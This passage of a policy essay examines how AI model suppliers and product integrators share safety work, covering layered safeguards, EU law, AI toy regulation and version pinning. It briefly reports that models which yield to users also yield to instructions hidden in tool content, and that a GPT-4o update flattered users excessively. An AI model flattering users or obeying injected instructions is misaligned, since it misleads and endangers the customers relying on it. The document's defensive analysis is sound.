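The highest failure rate Liu and colleagues measured for a single rule was 4.15 percent. If three rules each failed independently at that rate, at least one would fail in about 12 percent of cases (1 − 0.9585³). All five models failed more often than that when two or three rules applied together. Each rule was harder to follow when the model had to follow others at the same time.

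Using one model for two layers is probably riskier still. McCauley and colleagues found that models that gave way to users also tended to give way to instructions hidden in tool content, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a model that is weak in one layer will also be weak in the other. But the correlation compares models, not individual requests, so it doesn't prove that a filter and an assistant built on the same model would miss the same questions.

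Limits are most likely to fail independently when they work by different means. A permission check doesn't use the customer's question as input, so the wording can't affect the result. If the locker program requires a matching card and a pharmacist's sign-off, a customer who persuades the model to ignore its instructions still needs both to open someone else's locker. Even these limits can fail together, for example if one update replaces the model and resets the connector's permissions.

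For the text on the screen, where every layer has to judge words, the integrator can test the layers together instead of assuming that they fail independently. They would send the same questions, including disguised and combined ones, through the complete kiosk and count the dangerous answers that reach the screen. If 30,000 questions produce none, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that mix of questions, however closely the layers' failures are related.

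## Who should do the work: the supplier or the integrator?

Only the integrator can test the complete kiosk, because no other firm has one. But the integrator can't see how the supplier trained the model, and often can't stop the supplier from changing it. Each firm can therefore argue that the other should do most of the work.

The case for the supplier rests on knowledge and access. The supplier has the weights, the training records and people who know how to bring out hidden skills. It can also retrain the model, which most integrators can't do with a closed one. Having the supplier test the model also avoids duplication. If 1,000 integrators each spent $20,000 testing the same model for dangerous skills, they would spend $20 million on something the supplier could find out once. Many integrators are also small firms, such as toymakers, that know their own trade but little about language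 models.

The argument for giving the work to the integrator is that harm depends on how the model is used. If a supplier tried to protect children by removing a model's knowledge of where to find knives, the model couldn't help adult cooks find them either. The integrator knows who will use the product, chooses what to connect to the model, and can replace free text with a list of approved sentences. It can also decide not to sell the product.

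These arguments mostly support giving the two firms different jobs. The supplier is better placed to find out what the model can do, and the integrator to decide what the product should let it do. The arguments conflict over how much the supplier must tell the integrator, how much it should ask in return, and who pays when somebody gets hurt.

### What European law requires

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, the supplier of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and it must contain at least the items in the Act's Annex XII. These include:

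- the tasks the supplier intends the model to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed for integration
- where the training data came from and how the supplier selected it

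The first item covers intended tasks, so it leaves out most latent capabilities. The annex also doesn't require test results or a list of known failures. The kiosk's integrator could receive every item and still not know how readily the model gives advice on doses. The general duty to explain capabilities and limitations is broader than the annex, but the supplier largely decides how much detail satisfies it. Suppliers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to answer integrators' requests for more information, normally within 14 days, so the integrator could ask them about doses.

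The duty to inform integrators doesn't apply to free, open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as posing a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, though suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

The integrator has the heavier duties if the product is "high-risk", which covers certain uses listed in the Act and some AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A firm that builds such a system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider, and must manage its risks, document it and have it assessed. Under Article 25, a firm that didn't build the system also becomes its provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of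 an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital would become the provider of a general office assistant it had bought if it set the assistant to triage emergency patients. The original provider then has to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This would help with many of the problems in earlier sections, but the kiosk probably isn't high-risk, so its integrator would have to negotiate such terms without a legal requirement. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, as the Commission had proposed, to December 2027 for the listed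 uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Fine-tuning a model rarely turns an integrator into a model supplier. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand pharmacy conversations would use far less.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring least privilege. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, so that these don't compromise the product's security. They must also limit the product's attack surfaces, the points where an attacker could get in, and process only the data that the intended purpose requires. A kiosk with an unused mailbox connection and a live microphone would have trouble meeting either requirement. If the integrator finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix its own product and tell whoever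 maintains the component. The supplier of a connector sold as a separate product has the same duties for the connector.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model rented over the internet, because the Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for designing, which doesn't obviously describe another company's general model.

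The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, determines who compensates injured people. It treats software as a product and allows claims against component makers. If the kiosk tells a customer to take a double dose and the customer ends up in hospital, the customer can claim from the integrator, and also from the model's supplier if a defect in the model made the kiosk defective. If both are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either.

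But the supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the kiosk or from the integrator's instructions. This defence suits latent capabilities well, because the supplier can argue that a general model is meant to answer questions about medicines and that the integrator chose to connect it to a screen in a pharmacy. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive, but the integrator will probably bear most claims about capabilities that worked as the supplier intended.

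### What model suppliers asked toymakers

In the toy market, suppliers left most of the work to integrators. OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't allow anyone under 13 to use their chatbots, and Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18, but other firms can build the same models into toys for young children.

In March 2026, PIRG, a consumer organisation that tests chatbot toys, studied how AI suppliers check the firms that build products on their models. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, PIRG's researchers signed up for developer access with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes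 each.

Google prohibits developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were advertised as running on them. OpenAI permits some toymakers to use its models and considers those toymakers responsible for protecting children. It told PIRG that its rules bind every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors.

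PIRG tested only the sign-up process, so its study doesn't measure how well suppliers monitor developers afterwards. A question on the sign-up form wouldn't stop a developer who lied, but it would tell the supplier which honest customers were making toys. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a supplier should at least want that list. Without it, the supplier can't apply stricter settings to toymakers' accounts, and a classifier has to assess a three-year-old's question about knives without information about the child's age. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because Article 53 requires suppliers to inform integrators but doesn't require integrators to inform suppliers.

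### A suspended toymaker

A supplier can also cut off an integrator after something goes wrong. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the Singapore firm behind the Kumma bear, in November 2025 after PIRG published its tests. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out a safety review, strengthened its safeguards and resumed sales within weeks.

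It is hard to tell what the suspension achieved. When PIRG published its March study, FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI said the firm's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or switched to one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) reports that by November 2026 PIRG had found that FoloToy had fixed the earlier problems, but that it was less clear which model the bear used. The improvement could have come from FoloToy's safeguards, a better model or both, and nobody outside the firm can tell which.

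OpenAI had similar trouble with Alilo, which makes the plastic rabbit that PIRG tested. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, and was investigating whether the toymaker used its service (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). An integrator may reach a model through another firm's account, so the supplier can't always identify the final product. This weakens the argument that suppliers should police every use, but strengthens the argument that they should ask customers what they are building and whether they resell access.

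US politicians have mostly focused on the toys' sellers. In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to use its full authority against companies that engage in unfair or deceptive practices, and criticised sellers for claiming educational benefits without evidence.

### Retailers and lawmakers step in

In November 2026, retailers pulled AI toys from sale, which neither suppliers nor toymakers had done. Tangermann reported that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove a plush cat from their online stores after NBC News tested it and contacted them. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that within days, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled products that PIRG had flagged.

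Amazon went further at the start of December and began requiring brands to get its approval before selling AI toys. According to *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), a toy must suit children, follow privacy laws, obtain parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control the child's activity and data. Amazon hasn't explained how it will test whether a toy suits children. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Fairplay, one of the groups that had campaigned for the removals, said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that the approval process should be open to scrutiny.

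The removals were also blunt. They affected Miko, which says its robot had the most consistent safeguards of the toys in PIRG's 2026 report. A retailer can act quickly because it controls the listing, but it knows even less about a toy's model than the toymaker does. Unless approval depends on tests of the finished toy, an integrator who has done the work may get no more credit than one who hasn't.

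A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), will temporarily ban making or selling toys that include a "companion chatbot". It defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. The governor approved the law on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. Amazon told KQED that it won't sell the toys in California once the ban begins (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*). Giella reports that New York has a five-year ban for toys aimed at children of 12 and under, which starts on 22 February 2027.

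Under the California law, a product's latent capabilities could make it a companion chatbot, whatever the toymaker intended. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A spelling toy built on a general model could be covered if a child can befriend it. A toy that only plays recorded sentences chosen by a model might not be, since its responses are less adaptive, but a court would have to decide.

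Elsewhere the law uses different tests. It exempts a bot used only for customer service, so the kiosk would be exempt because of its use. It also exempts a video-game character, but only if the character can talk only about the game and "cannot discuss" self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or mental health. Few developers could promise that a general model restrained only by instructions would meet those conditions.

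The ban applies to whoever makes or sells the toy, and a company that only rents out the model appears to do neither. People injured by a violation can sue under rules the California Legislature had already passed for companion chatbots. They can seek a court order to stop it and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

Critics consider the ban too broad. Reason Foundation argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that it would deny children potentially useful technology and discourage investment. The objection has some merit, because a toymaker can't get an exemption by showing good test results. Supporters can reply that there is no accepted test for such a toy to pass. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the four-year ban as a pause and notes that an earlier version of the bill covered children up to 18.

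### When the model changes after the product ships

A single approval can't address later changes to a toy's behavior. Pendley, a trial lawyer, notes that a toy a grandparent buys in November may behave quite differently by February because the maker can change its software remotely. The supplier of a hosted model, one that runs on the supplier's own computers, can also change the model without the toymaker's involvement.

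Aviation handles this through configuration control. The firm records the exact version of every part and assesses each change before the new part goes into an aircraft. A hosted model can escape that control in several ways:

- The product asks for a general name, such as "latest", and the supplier assigns that name to a newer model.
- The supplier keeps the model but changes the filters or software around it.
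- The supplier retires the version that the product uses.
- The supplier closes the integrator's account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy.

Version pinning deals with the first. The integrator requests a specific, usually dated, version, and the product keeps using it when a newer one comes out. This matters because the supplier's own checks can miss a change for the worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because the model flattered users excessively, although the update had done well in most of the company's tests.

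Pinning a model version doesn't freeze the systems that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in its systems for running Claude models, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The models' weights hadn't changed, so a customer who had pinned a version could still have been affected.

The integrator can look for such changes by sending the model the same questions every night. Suppose a change alters the model's correct response to 1 percent of customers' questions. If the integrator uses 300 randomly chosen customer questions, at least one will reveal the change with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This works best where the model picks from approved sentences, because a program can easily detect a different choice. With free text, the wording varies from night to night even if the model hasn't changed,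 so the integrator first has to measure how much.

Pinning only postpones a model's retirement, so the integrator also needs a notice period in which to test the replacement. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days for its publicly released models. By the rule of three, the integrator needs 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The model can produce those in an afternoon, but if a person spends 30 seconds judging each one, the checking takes 250 hours. One full-time employee could finish within the 60 days, but with little time left to fix anything. A claim of 1 in a million would take 25,000 hours of checking, so the integrator would need a large team or an automated judge it had good reason to trust.

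Pendley proposes that a toymaker should have to retest a toy whenever it switches AI suppliers, adds conversational abilities or changes the content filter. The toymaker would pay, the supplier would cooperate, and an independent evaluator would assess significant changes. Aviation has a similar system, and the proposal assigns testing to the firm that knows how the component will be used. However, retesting could delay urgent repairs. FoloToy made its bear safer through software, and a long evaluation would have left the old version talking to children in the meantime. The integrator can avoid this by building in a way to switch off conversation immediately, then testing the repair before switching it back on.

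### What chip makers tell their customers

An avionics firm can control its configuration partly because chip makers tell it what has changed. AC 20-152A assumes a steady supply of errata and change notices, and the chip industry has conventions for providing them. Under standards from the industry body JEDEC, a manufacturer normally gives 90 days' notice before shipping a chip with a major change. When it discontinues a chip, customers normally have six months to place a last order and a year to take delivery.

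| | Chip maker | Supplier of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Errata for each revision of the chip, often with workarounds | Test results at release and occasional incident reports, but rarely a list of faults for each version |
| Changes | A notice before changed chips ship | Release notes for new versions, with less about filters and the software that runs the model |
| Withdrawal | Time for a last order | A retirement date, or immediate suspension for breaking the rules |
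| After withdrawal | Chips in stock still work | The product stops working unless the integrator has moved to another model |

Part of the difference is unavoidable, because an erratum describes a departure from the data sheet, and nobody can write a data sheet for everything a general model should do. But for each version, a supplier could still publish the unwanted behaviour it knows about, the conditions that trigger it and any workaround. It could also announce changes to its filters in advance, except urgent security fixes, as chip makers do for manufacturing changes. The supplier would do this work once, and every integrator could use it.

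The last row of the table is harder to change through better paperwork. A firm that depends on a discontinued chip can buy enough to last for years, but no one can stockpile a service. The nearest equivalent is an openly available model that the integrator downloads and runs itself. The supplier can't alter or withdraw that copy, so the integrator gains the configuration control expected in aviation. But the integrator must also run the model, watch for misuse and replace the model when somebody finds a serious weakness. Under the AI Act, the supplier of such a model might not have to give the integrator any documentation.
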